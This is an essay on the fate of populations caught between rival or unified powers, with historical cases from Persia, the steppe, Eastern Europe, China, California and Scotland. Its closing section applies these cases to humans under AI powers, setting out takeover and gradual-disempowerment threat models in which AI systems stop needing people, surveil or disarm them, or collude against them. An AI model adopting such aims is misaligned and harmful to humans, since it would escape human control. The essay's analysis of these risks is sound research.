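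Abbas took Erevan in June 1604, but a strong Ottoman counter-offensive soon forced him to retreat. He ordered his troops to destroy crops and pastures and take the population to Persia. Encyclopaedia Iranica puts the number of deportees at more than 400,000. They set out in the cold and rain of late autumn, crossed the river Aras and spent the winter in the mountains. The following spring, the Persians moved them again. In Armenia, a famine between 1605 and 1607 drove away many of those who had avoided deportation, according to the Armenian website Azad-Hye.

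Abbas treated Julfa's merchants better. They had three days' notice, kept their movable wealth and got land for a new town, New Julfa, beside his capital, Isfahan. There they built mansions and churches and came to dominate Persia's foreign trade. Arak'el quotes the shah as saying that he had brought them "not for their benefit, but for ours". If the whole of Julfa had 10,000 people, its residents were only about one in forty of the deportees, so we can learn little from New Julfa's prosperity about how the rest fared.

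Historians disagree about whether Abbas planned the resettlement or improvised it during the retreat, and Maeda's *The Forced Migrations and Reorganisation of the Regional Order in the Caucasus* describes both views. The good treatment of the merchants suggests some economic purpose, but destroying the crops makes sense only because an Ottoman army was coming. Otherwise, Abbas would have been destroying his own future tax revenue. Like Olson's roving bandit, he had no reason to spare land he expected to lose.

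### Raids for captives on the steppe

The Crimean Khanate, a Tatar state under Ottoman protection, earned much of its income by capturing people in Poland-Lithuania and Muscovy (the Russian state around Moscow) and selling them. A raiding party rode quietly across the steppe, built a fortified camp and spread out from it as far as 140 km, burning buildings and seizing captives. Most captives walked in chains to Crimea, where merchants bought them for Constantinople and other Ottoman cities.

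The raiders mostly wanted young adults and often left small children behind. In 1672 people from the Polish town of Zamość sent carts to collect more than 200 children from the fields and forests. After heavy losses in 1624, the Bishop of Przemyśl let people remarry if their husbands or wives had been enslaved, because so few captives came back.

Kołodziejczyk explains where the older estimates come from. The Polish historian Maurycy Horn estimated about 7,000 captives a year, using sworn statements by nobles, who could claim tax relief for lost peasants and so had a reason to report as many as possible. The Russian historian Aleksej Novosel'skij estimated 3,000 to 4,000 a year for Muscovy, using reports by provincial governors, who had the opposite incentive because large losses made them look incompetent. Together these make roughly 10,000 a year, or two million between 1500 and 1700 if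 the rate held throughout.

Charnysh and Lall (2026), in *Consequences of the Black Sea Slave Trade*, give a much higher estimate of 5.2 million captives between 1453 and 1774, equal to more than a quarter of Eastern Europe's population in 1400. They found records of 2,511 raids, in which raiders took at least 3.64 million people, but the sources give no number of captives for 56 percent of the raids. They estimated the missing numbers from the place, date and size of each raiding party. Assuming that these raids were as large as the others would have given a total of 8.3 million, but chroniclers were probably more likely to record numbers for big raids. The study covers a longer period and a larger area than the older estimate, but that explains only part of the gap. Many of its numbers come from chronicles, and Charnysh and Lall advise readers to treat them as orders of magnitude.

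Governments sometimes gave up frontier people to end a war. Polish negotiators settled the Tatar campaigns of 1649, 1653 and 1667 by formally allowing the invaders to leave with their captives. These settlements helped people in Warsaw, but the captives became slaves.

Over time, both states built forts and kept permanent troops near the steppe. Muscovy's lines of defence ran for hundreds of kilometres, and what its subjects owed the state rose sixfold in the sixteenth century, adjusted for inflation. Charnysh and Lall find that towns exposed to raids later became about a fifth larger than they would otherwise have been, because soldiers, settlers and trade followed the forts. Some of the settlers had been forced to move. Others were runaway serfs, and garrison commanders had orders to keep them rather than return them, so the frontier gave some people an exit option. But, as with the Mongol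 peace, the later growth did not help the people whom raiders had already sold into slavery.

### Suspicion in the lands between Hitler and Stalin

When two powers expect to fight over a region, each may treat the people living there as agents of the other. In August 1937 the Soviet secret police began an operation against a Polish spy network that did not exist. In little more than a year, they shot about 111,000 people, most of them Soviet citizens of Polish descent. A Polish surname or a relative across the border could make someone a suspect. After Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, both killed educated Poles who might have led a resistance. Later, in German-occupied Belarus, partisans came to villages for food, and German troops burned villages they suspected of providing it. A farmer who refused the partisans risked punishment as a collaborator.

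In *Bloodlands* (2010), the historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the Nazi and Soviet regimes murdered 14 million people in this region between 1932 and 1945. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2010) quotes him as saying that none of them was a soldier on active duty, although they include Soviet prisoners of war whom the Germans starved. The Nation's *Between Hitler and Stalin* sums up his argument by saying that most victims died because they lived in the wrong place.

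That argument fits some of the 14 million much better than others. By Snyder's count, German and Soviet forces shot about 200,000 Polish citizens in divided Poland. The Soviet regime shot 300,000 people in the region during the terror of 1937–38, and the Germans shot 700,000 civilians in reprisals. These 1.2 million killings, less than a tenth of the total, are the ones most closely linked to suspicion of disloyalty. Most of the other victims were Jews whom the Germans murdered (5.4 million), Soviet citizens whom the Germans starved (4.2 million), and people who died in the famine that Stalin's government caused in Ukraine in 1932–33 (3.3 million).

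Rivalry contributed to some of these deaths too. Stalin feared that Poland would exploit unrest in Ukraine, and Germany could reach most of Europe's Jews only by conquering Poland and the western Soviet Union. But both regimes were also willing to kill enormous numbers of people who did not live between them. The Nazis deported Jews from France and Greece to their deaths, and more than a million people starved in Soviet Kazakhstan, thousands of kilometres from Germany.

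Snyder's critics have questioned his choice of dates as well as his choice of region. Sémelin (2013), in *Timothy Snyder and his Critics*, lists the dates first among the objections, and Times Higher Education's *Bloodlands* (2011) notes that mass death in these lands lasted from 1914 to the early 1950s. The historian Richard Evans thought Snyder neglected Stalin's Russian victims. A review in Essays in History, also called *Bloodlands*, describes the 14 million as a selective number that leaves out some of those killed in the region. The figure shows how dangerous the region was, but we can't use it as a count of deaths caused by rivalry.

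### Which states disappeared?

Half the countries on a map of the world from 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death*. Fazal (2004) argues in *State Death in the International System* that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and grow stronger. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, and whoever moves first gets the land. Her statistical tests, which account for differences in power and alliances, support this argument. State death has become rare since 1945, which she attributes partly to a changed attitude towards conquest.

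Rivals can also ease their fears of each other by dividing the buffer state between them. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottomans, which alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a plan for all three powers to take land from Poland-Lithuania, so that none gained too much on the others. The partition of 1772 put roughly a third of the country's people under their rule. After the Poles adopted a stronger constitution in 1791, Russia invaded, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia took more land. All three powers divided the rest in 1795.

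The death of a state doesn't necessarily kill its people. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, but warns that famine and forced migration can follow. Most Polish peasants were serfs before the partitions and remained serfs under new rulers. But some lost a chance of better conditions when the 1794 rising against the partitions failed. Its leader, Tadeusz Kościuszko, needed peasants to fight and promised them personal freedom and less labour for their lords. Russian and Prussian troops defeated him within months. Russian soldiers also massacred thousands of people, many of them civilians, when they stormed Praga, a suburb of Warsaw.

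### The Great Lakes, where rivals needed allies

Rivalry protected some people who lived between empires. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes the peoples around the North American Great Lakes, many of them refugees from Iroquois attacks in the seventeenth century. France claimed the region but had few colonists. It needed these peoples to supply furs and to fight the British, whose colonies were far more populous.

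The French governor therefore gave them gunpowder, cloth and other gifts, and mediated their quarrels. White calls the result a middle ground, where neither side could simply impose its will and each had to appeal to the other's customs. For example, if an Indian killed a Frenchman, French law called for execution, while local custom allowed the killer's relatives to make amends with gifts or captives. French commanders often accepted a compromise because an execution could lose them an ally.

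British traders offered cheaper goods, so a village that disliked French terms could turn to them, but doing so was dangerous. In 1752, Ojibwe and Ottawa warriors allied with France destroyed Pickawillany, a Miami town that had welcomed British traders, and killed its leader.

After Britain conquered Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back gifts and gunpowder to Native nations because he no longer had to compete with France for their support. In 1763 warriors from many of these nations captured eight British forts. The British then resumed the gifts and tried to keep colonists east of the Appalachian Mountains. Native nations could therefore still win concessions from a single power by fighting, at least while Britain found the war too expensive.

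The American Revolution again gave Native nations two powers to play off against each other. Britain kept Detroit after 1783 and supplied nations resisting American settlement, who killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle in 1791. But when American troops defeated them at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the nearby British garrison shut its gates to the retreating warriors. In 1795 they gave up most of Ohio. Many fought beside Britain again in the War of 1812, but Britain dropped its demand for an Indian buffer state in the peace talks. The United States then no longer had to compete with Britain for their support, and from the 1830s it forced many of them to move west of the Mississippi.

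### What separated protection from ruin?

The Great Lakes peoples were useful allies who could fight and change sides, and they kept their land for as long as the rival powers needed them. Julfa's merchants were also useful, but they couldn't defend their town. They were deported, though their value got them better treatment. Raiders valued villagers on the steppe only as slaves.

On the same steppe, the Cossacks, armed communities that included many runaway peasants, fared better than unarmed farmers. Poland-Lithuania and Muscovy both paid Cossacks to guard the frontier. In 1648 Cossacks rebelled against Poland in alliance with the Crimean Khanate, and in 1654 their leaders turned to the tsar. *Cossacks as Captive-takers in the Ottoman Black Sea Region* finds that Cossacks also took captives, though far fewer than the Tatars did.

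Staying neutral without weapons could be fatal even around the Great Lakes. During the American Revolution, a group of Delaware Indians who had become pacifist Christians lived between the British at Detroit and the Americans at Fort Pitt. Britain's allies suspected them of helping the Americans and forced them from their villages in 1781. When some came back for their corn the next spring, American militiamen accused them of helping the other side and killed 96 at Gnadenhutten, more than a third of them children.

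Changing sides could save people for a time but also make them look disloyal. When Abbas's troops reached the town of Nakhichevan, local soldiers in Ottoman service cut off their long beards, put on Persian uniforms and kept their posts. Maeda shows that early in his reign Abbas was also forgiving towards tribes that had submitted to the Ottomans, because he was too weak to punish them. Once he was secure, he had some of their leaders killed. The leader of one tribe died in a local conflict around 1612, and the court historian presented his death as a consequence of having once cooperated with the Ottomans.

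The balance between the rivals therefore mattered as much as anything the people between them did. France and Britain could not fill the Great Lakes region with soldiers, so they had to bargain with the people who lived there. Germany and the Soviet Union could occupy whole countries and police their villages, so although both recruited some local helpers, neither needed the consent of the population as a whole.

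### Where did the danger go after unification?

When one power took over a contested region, the old frontier could become a safe interior. As Russia's forts moved south, farmers could settle land that raiders had kept nearly empty, and Russia annexed Crimea in 1783. Kyiv was almost deserted for decades after repeated raids, but by the end of the nineteenth century it had nearly a quarter of a million people.

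The danger then moved to the empire's new frontier, much as people near the steppe had remained in danger under China's unified dynasties. Russia fought its next long wars in the Caucasus. In the 1860s its army burned the villages of the Circassians, who lived along the Black Sea coast, and drove hundreds of thousands of them into the Ottoman Empire. Many died on the way. The government settled Cossacks and others on the land, as Qin had sent settlers to its new frontiers.

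Crimea also stopped being an interior region when the German army occupied it during the Second World War. Some Crimean Tatars served the Germans, and others fought in the Soviet army. When Soviet troops returned in 1944, Stalin accused the Tatars of treason and deported nearly all of them, including the families of men still fighting for him, to Central Asia.

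## What happened to people whom rulers did not need?

France bargained with the peoples of the Great Lakes because it needed them as allies, and most rulers needed peasants to grow food, pay taxes and fight. But some rulers wanted land more than they wanted the people living on it, and others had enough income from sources other than their subjects. If need restrained rulers, people should have fared worse under these rulers.

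### The plan to turn north China into pasture

Around 1229, during the war against the Jin, a group of Mongol nobles wanted to turn north China's farmland into pasture. Led by a court official named Begder, they told the new khan, Ögedei, that his Chinese subjects were useless and that he should wipe them out. The court was getting very little from the farmers at the time. Sletneva (2022), in *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi*, explains that Mongol commanders kept what they took from the districts they captured, so they grew rich while the treasury was empty.

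Yelü Chucai, the court astrologer, told Ögedei that taxes on land, trade, salt, alcohol, vinegar, iron and mines could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and 400,000 bushels of grain a year. Ögedei let him try. Yelü Chucai set up ten tax offices, staffed them with former Jin officials, and in 1231 showed Ögedei receipts that matched his promise.

Yelü Chucai argued in the same way when Kaifeng was about to fall. The city had resisted, so the general Subutai wanted to kill everyone in it. Yelü Chucai asked what use the land would be without people. The khan, Ögedei, hesitated until Yelü Chucai added that craftsmen, officials and rich families had all gathered in the city. Ögedei then spared everyone except the Jin royal clan.

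Both stories come from the inscription for Yelü Chucai's tomb, which the scholar Song Zizhen wrote in 1267. *Sino-Mongol culture contacts in the XIII century* (de Rachewiltz, 1960) contains a translation. Song had known Yelü Chucai and drew on earlier papers that are now lost. But Yelü Chucai's son, by then a chief minister, asked Song to write the inscription, and neither the Persian historians nor the Mongols' own *Secret History* mentions Yelü Chucai. The inscription also claims that 1.47 million households had taken shelter in Kaifeng, which would be around seven million people.

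Later writers may have embellished the story. Humble (2018), in *Biographical rhetorics*, starts from the biography of Yelü Chucai in the Yuan dynasty's official history. He finds that the compilers, who worked in haste between 1368 and 1370, shaped some of the history's biographies to make government by officials look virtuous and the alternatives look bad. The Mongols did take large areas of farmland for grazing, so the dispute is believable, but we can't be sure that anyone at court seriously planned to kill the whole population.

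The khan's need for revenue gave him reason to keep the farmers alive, but also to tax them heavily. The yearly silver quota rose from 10,000 ingots (the 500,000 ounces Yelü Chucai had promised) to 22,000 after the conquest of Henan. It doubled again when a merchant, Abd al-Rahman, bid for the right to collect it. Yelü Chucai protested that this would make people so poor that they turned to robbery. By 1243 the salt monopoly in a single region brought in 900,000 ounces. Although Sletneva considers this a sign of an efficient tax policy, the money came from the people who bought the salt.

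### The destruction of the Dzungars

The Dzungars were western Mongol herders in what is now northern Xinjiang. The Qing had fought them on and off since the 1690s. In 1755 the Qianlong emperor took advantage of a civil war among them and conquered them almost without a fight. He planned to divide them among several loyal khans, but Amursana, a Dzungar prince who had helped the invaders, wanted to rule them all and rebelled within months.

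*The Qing Extermination of the Zünghars* (2023) attributes the mass killing that followed to the failure of this first attempt to absorb the Dzungars into the empire. Famine and disease made the fighting worse as it went on, and the emperor ordered his troops to exterminate Dzungars who were holding out or had fled the invasion.

The usual figures come from the scholar Wei Yuan, who wrote almost a century later. He estimated that there had been about 600,000 Dzungars. By his account, Qing troops killed 30 percent (180,000), smallpox killed 40 percent (240,000), and 20 percent (120,000) fled to Russia or the Kazakhs. That leaves 60,000, many of them women and children whom the army handed out as slaves. The percentages are suspiciously round, and nobody had taken a reliable census of the Dzungars.

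The Qing may have killed the Dzungars because they wanted the land and had no use for herders. The emperor's treatment of a neighbouring people supports this explanation. In 1759 he finished conquering the Muslim farmers of the oases further south. He left most of them on their land, taxed them through local leaders, and moved some north to grow grain where Dzungars had lived.

But in 1771, when about 70,000 Torghuts, western Mongol herders like the Dzungars, arrived after a terrible journey from the Volga, the emperor gave them animals and pasture. So he accepted herders who seemed loyal. He destroyed the Dzungars because he had decided they would never submit, and he could afford to because it cost him almost no revenue.

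### California after the gold rush

California's ranches depended on Native workers when the United States took the territory from Mexico in the 1840s. Miners found gold in 1848, and by 1852 more than 200,000 newcomers had arrived. They wanted the land and the rivers, and many could do the work Native people had done.

In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. He counts about 9,500 to 16,000 killings by soldiers, militias and vigilantes, or roughly a tenth of the decline. Disease, hunger and forced labour caused most of the rest. Hunger also led to killings. Mining ruined salmon streams, and cattle ate the plants that people gathered. When hungry people killed cattle, settlers attacked their villages in revenge.

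Some employers still wanted Native labour, but this didn't protect the workers much. A state law of 1850 let employers hire people whom officials had arrested as vagrants and keep Native children as apprentices, which made kidnapping profitable. An employer who could buy another worker cheaply lost little if one died. So a ruler or employer can need workers in general without a reason to look after any particular one.

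### The Highland Clearances

Scottish Highland chiefs once wanted as many tenants as possible, because their tenants fought for them. After the British army crushed the Jacobite rising in 1746, Parliament took away the chiefs' private courts and military rights, and the chiefs became landlords who cared mainly about rent. Sheep farmers could pay much more than the old tenants. Between 1807 and 1821, agents of the Countess of Sutherland and her husband evicted thousands of people from inland valleys and offered most of them small plots on the coast.

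These people lost their homes and most of their land, but few lost their lives. The county of Sutherland had about 23,600 people in 1811 and 23,800 in 1821, although births would have hidden some emigration. Landlords had to give notice and obtain eviction orders. Men working for the estate's agent, Patrick Sellar, burned the house an old woman was in, and she died a few days later. Prosecutors put Sellar on trial, but a jury made up mostly of landowners acquitted him in 1816. The law therefore gave these people only weak protection, though California's Native people rarely had even that.

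On the west coast, landlords needed workers for a while longer, to gather seaweed and burn it to make kelp, a source of chemicals for soap and glass. They interfered with tenants' freedom by supporting an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. When the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, many of the same estates interfered again by encouraging people to leave.

Emigration and relief both limited the harm. When the Highland potato crop failed in 1846, churches, charities and some landlords fed the hungry, and far fewer people died than in Ireland. But in 1851 Colonel John Gordon shipped more than 1,500 people from his Hebridean islands to Canada, some of them by force. Highlanders could find land overseas partly because other settlers had taken it from the people who lived there.

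### Do rulers who need taxes provide more?

The anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher turned the idea that need restrains rulers into a general theory in *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008). Taxpayers can hide grain, move away or rebel, so a ruler who lives on their taxes has to win their cooperation by providing public goods, such as roads, water and fair courts, and by controlling his officials. A ruler whose income comes from his own estates, slaves or foreign trade has less reason to do this.

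Suppose two kings each receive 100 sacks of grain a year. The first gets 90 of them from taxes and the second only 10. If a fifth of taxpayers hide their harvest, the first king loses 18 sacks and the second loses 2. The first king would gain from spending up to 18 sacks on wells and honest judges if that persuaded everyone to pay.

Blanton and Fargher tested the theory on 30 premodern states, including classical Athens, Ming China, the Aztec empire and Asante in West Africa. They used histories and ethnographies to score each state on its sources of revenue, the public goods it provided, its control over officials and the limits on its rulers. States that relied more on taxing a broad population tended to provide more public goods. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small, and the scores depend on how the two men interpreted very uneven sources. The causation could also run the other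 way, since people may pay taxes more willingly where the roads are already good. The study also covers only states and their subjects, so it leaves out anyone a state had killed or driven away.

In *Food, markets, and governance*, Blanton and Feinman explain that Han dynasty officials, for example, valued small farmers as taxpayers, while great landowners often avoided paying their share. If a bad year forced a small farmer to become a landlord's tenant, the treasury could lose his taxes. The state therefore supported farmers by buying grain above the market price when it was cheap, and sold it at low prices when it was scarce.

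Even a ruler who needs his farmers can serve them poorly. Emperor Wu's iron monopoly raised money, and he may also have meant it to give farmers cheap tools. But in 81 BCE, scholars at a court debate complained that the state's tools were expensive and bad.

### States that live on oil

Modern oil states are the closest thing to a large test of what happens when governments stop needing taxes, because their governments get income from owning oil rather than from their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Oil wealth also did less than other kinds of growth to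 move people into education and industrial jobs.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found the opposite. They followed each country over a long period, and growing dependence on oil or minerals did not undermine democracy. Comparing different countries can mislead. Suppose a country has had dictators and weak courts for a century. Few people dare to build factories there, so when companies find oil, it makes up nearly all of the country's exports. A comparison with other countries would then suggest that oil causes dictatorship, although the dictators came first. The published version (2011) describes such lasting differences between countries as the most serious source of bias in earlier studies.

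Ross replied in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that the effect appeared only around 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. If he is right, a study covering a much longer period could miss the effect by averaging it with decades when there was none. This explanation seems the best way to reconcile the findings, though it rests on only a few decades of evidence.

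A government that doesn't need taxes can neglect its people, but it doesn't have to. The Gulf monarchies tax their citizens very little and still give them free schools and health care, perhaps because even a rich ruler fears a revolt. Botswana held regular elections and spent much of its diamond money on schools and roads. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers became extremely wealthy after companies found oil in the 1990s, while the country's child vaccination rates stayed among the lowest in the world.

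The Gulf states need workers, but they hire most of them abroad. In Qatar almost nine in ten residents are foreigners, and for decades they could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Employers could send them home and hire others, so each worker had little bargaining power even though the country depended on their labour.

### Did it matter whether power was divided?

The Qing had no equal rival on the steppe, and the United States had none in California. These cases fit the fear that a single power can do as it likes with people it doesn't need. But Germany had rivals on the borders of its colony in what is now Namibia, and it still tried to destroy the Herero, a cattle-herding people, after they rebelled in 1904. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into a desert and ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man they found. Britain held the land on the other side of the desert,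 but only a small number survived the crossing. The Herero had numbered perhaps 80,000, and a 1911 count found about 15,000 left in the colony.

Rival states helped people most when they offered refuge or wanted the people for themselves. If Wei Yuan's figures are roughly right, twice as many Dzungars fled to Russia or the Kazakhs as survived under the Qing. War with a rival could also make taxpayers more valuable to their ruler, as it probably did in north China, where the Mongol armies needed supplies. But a state with rivals could still neglect its people, as Blanton and Feinman judge that England's uncaring and highly extractive government did for centuries. Their best example of a state that protected commoners is the Han, which ruled a unified China. Judging from these few cases, what happened to people depended more on whether anyone with power wanted them alive than on how many powers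 there were.

Rulers sometimes held back for other reasons. When Ögedei fell gravely ill in 1241, Yelü Chucai blamed recent bad omens on unjust imprisonments and, according to his tomb inscription, obtained an amnesty. Cost was a less reliable restraint. In 1851 federal commissioners in California argued that feeding Native people for a year was cheaper than fighting them for a week. They signed eighteen treaties promising them land, but the Senate rejected all eighteen.

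Several considerations worked against destroying the Herero. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected because settlers needed Herero labour. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Kaiser that Trotha's order to destroy them was unchristian, impractical, bad for the colony's economy and harmful to Germany's reputation abroad. The Kaiser withdrew the order after about two months. The army then put the survivors in labour camps, where roughly half of the prisoners died.

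Such restraints often worked because the ruler still needed some of the people who objected. Bülow had to consider how churchgoers at home and governments abroad would react. The British Parliament gave Highland tenants secure rights to their plots in 1886, after years of protests and soon after many of them had gained the vote. The Qianlong emperor punished commanders who let Dzungars escape, and no church, parliament or foreign government could stop him.

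## What does this history imply for humans under rival or unified AI powers?

Ögedei spared north China's farmers because he wanted their taxes, while the Qianlong emperor gave up almost no tax revenue by destroying the Dzungars. An AI power could be in either position. It might need people indefinitely, need them only until machines could do their work, or not need them at all.

Few writers on AI use empires or rival states as direct evidence about what would happen to people under rival or unified AI powers. Most reason about incentives, sometimes with oil states as an example. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) comes closest. It lists ways neighbouring states limit the damage from a bad government, but it doesn't test them on historical cases. Any lesson from Rome or China is therefore an inference, and it depends on how closely an AI power would resemble a human ruler.

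### Would people lose their protection if nobody needed them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers a reason to school them and sometimes to grant them rights. Even dictators need police and soldiers who are willing to obey. If AI systems did all this work, governments and companies could ignore most people with little consequence to themselves.

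In this account, much of the danger comes from competition. A country that kept humans in its army and offices could fall behind one that replaced them, so each would be under pressure to automate. European kings who feared their neighbours had to recruit more peasants, but with capable AI, the same fear could lead a government to stop relying on people altogether.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen even in a booming economy. Suppose an acre of farmland feeds four people, and an AI company would pay $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A farmer would have to match that rent, which would add $5,000 a year to the cost of feeding each person. Someone with an income of $4,000 couldn't buy enough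 food, even though nobody set out to harm him. Highland landlords removed their tenants for much the same reason, because sheep farming brought in more rent.

A government could tax the company and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Oil states suggest that this isn't always disastrous. Norway already had a stable democracy and capable officials when it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to vote for it, staff its offices and serve in its army. An AI power might not need people for any of this, and its income wouldn't run out as oil does.

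*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, argues that most people could lose power this way, but probably not everyone. Wages would disappear, but humans would still own the companies and machines, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If the systems did what their owners wanted, a few people would become extremely powerful. Its guess is that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than well-behaved AI leaving all humans powerless.

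This is a good objection to the claim that losing wages must leave all humans powerless, but people who own nothing can take little comfort from it. Ownership also protects people only if somebody enforces it. An AI power answers to no human, so it could cancel shares much as conquerors took land, and the shareholders would have no court to appeal to.

### How much does AI still depend on people?

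In late 2026, AI systems still depend on people for nearly all physical work, including mining copper, building data centres, running power stations and replacing machines that fail. The most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. An AI power that lost these workers would soon start to fail. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, fewer than half would still work after seven years. Its power stations would probably stop long before that for lack of fuel and repairs.

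Human researchers have less leverage. AI is advancing faster at programming and research than at physical work, so AI systems may stop needing scientists well before they stop needing electricians. Better research could then speed up robotics. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robots prove much harder to build than software, people could remain necessary for generations.

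Even an AI power that needed some people wouldn't need everyone. The Mongols spared craftsmen in cities where they killed almost everybody else. An AI power could likewise protect chip engineers, and the farmers and doctors who kept them alive, and neglect the rest.

If an AI power needs human workers only temporarily, that need protects children least. Suppose it expects robots to replace human electricians in ten years. It gains from feeding the electricians it has, and perhaps from training a 20-year-old, but not from raising a newborn, who would be only ten when the robots replaced them. Its position is like that of Olson's roving bandit, who has no reason to invest in a harvest because he won't be there to collect it.

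While AI powers still needed people, people could try to bargain for lasting protection. But, like the farmers whom Qin hoped to attract, they would have no way to enforce the promise once they had given up their alternatives.

### Which of the old protections would still work?

| Protection | If an AI power needs people | If it needs them for a time | If it doesn't need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | It gains from keeping people productive, but may tax them heavily | It has less reason to invest in people as machines bring in more revenue | No protection; feeding people is only a cost |
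| Labour | Workers can bargain if they can refuse or leave | Scarce skills protect their owners until machines acquire them | No protection |
| Soldiers | It has to keep its troops loyal, but it also sends them to die | Protection ends when machines fight better | No protection, though also no conscription |
| Administrators | Officials can delay, soften or refuse orders | Officials keep some influence while they control equipment or records | No protection; no human has to carry out the order |
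| Revolt | Strikes and sabotage are costly to it | The threat is strong at first, but gives it a reason to disarm people | It works only if people can still damage something it values |
| Exit | It helps if a rival wants the people and the border is open | It helps people with skills that a rival lacks | It helps only if someone takes them in for another reason |

The number of AI powers matters most for whether people can leave. Thompson's economic model favours competing AI powers because people could leave one that took too much from them, but only if another would accept them. Under a single power, people could escape only by hiding, and that power could use cameras and drones to search hills that Chinese tax collectors never reached.

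If AI replaced human administrators, officials might no longer take bribes, which would spare people illegal charges like those Qing magistrates imposed. But AI officials wouldn't look away when a family hid its grain, and they wouldn't object to a massacre the way the governor of German South West Africa did when Trotha set out to destroy the Herero.

The threat of revolt could make people less safe. An AI power that still needs people has a reason to make concessions to them, and one that people can't harm may leave them alone. The most dangerous time could come in between, when the AI power no longer needs people but they can still harm it, for example by cutting its power lines.

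### Would people be safer under one AI power or several?

Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. A singleton could prevent arms races and other destructive competition. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. A bad singleton would also face none of the pressures that a bad state faces among rivals. Such a state may fall behind them, be invaded or lose people who emigrate, and its subjects may learn from better-run neighbours and demand reform.

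These checks have often been slow or harmful. In the example based on Chu and colleagues' model, the lenient ruler needed 250 years to take most of the harsh ruler's land. Invasions often killed the people they might have freed, and emigration helped Huguenot weavers more than French farmers. Most of the checks also helped commoners only if some rival ruler wanted those commoners. If no AI power wanted humans, one could overtake another without making anyone's life better.

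Farmers and armies competed to buy horses while they were useful, but once tractors and trucks were cheaper, competition made owners replace their horses sooner. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the related point that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single human institution rules the world.

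Rivalry could even put an AI power that spent more on people at a disadvantage. In Chu and colleagues' model, a lenient ruler benefited because his subjects had more children, who farmed and fought for him. If machines do the farming and fighting, a ruler who spends more on people has less to spend on machines.

Suppose two AI powers each start with an output of 100 units a year, and every unit they reinvest adds a fifth of a unit to the next year's output. The first reinvests everything and grows by 20 percent a year. The second always spends a tenth of its output on people and grows by 18 percent. After fifty years the first is 2.3 times as large. But if the second instead spends a fixed 10 units a year, it never falls more than 10 percent behind, because 10 units soon becomes a trivial share of its output.

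It matters a great deal whether the cost of keeping people alive would rise with the economy. A fixed number of people need a fixed amount of food, but the land and energy they use could become more valuable as AI systems found other uses for them. Redwood Research's fear that an industrial race would doom humans is most plausible early on, when keeping people alive is still a large expense and a lag of 10 percent might decide a war. A single AI power could be generous, as Qing emperors could keep taxes low, but it would have no competitor to give it a reason to be.

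*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes a compromise in which many AI agents, with human help, give some of their power to a common authority that restrains dangerous agents. The paper calls this an AI "Leviathan", after Hobbes's book. It says a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less risky than one powerful AI, but warns that they could collude against humans. Ancient kings colluded against their subjects in a similar way when they agreed to return each other's fugitives.

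*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one and several superintelligent systems "a real dilemma", because it would be hard to predict how several would interact, and a single one would have absolute power over humanity. People may not get to choose, since companies and countries that can't agree on a shared system may each build their own. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) replies that none of the arguments for rule by a single AI proves that such rule is certain.

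### Could trade give AI systems a reason to spare people?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, humans and AI systems will probably end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict badly harms both. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms, so that both sides can gain from many small trades. In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states.

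Trade can make peace possible between two rivals without guaranteeing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose peace is worth 60 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 20. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to 100, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 20 instead of nothing.

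Trade discourages an AI power from attacking people only while they have something worth buying. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, explains that where machines can cheaply replace workers, wages fall to about the cost of the machines. That could be less than a person needs to live on. People might still sell their work, but it would be worth too little to the AI power for the loss of trade to deter an attack.

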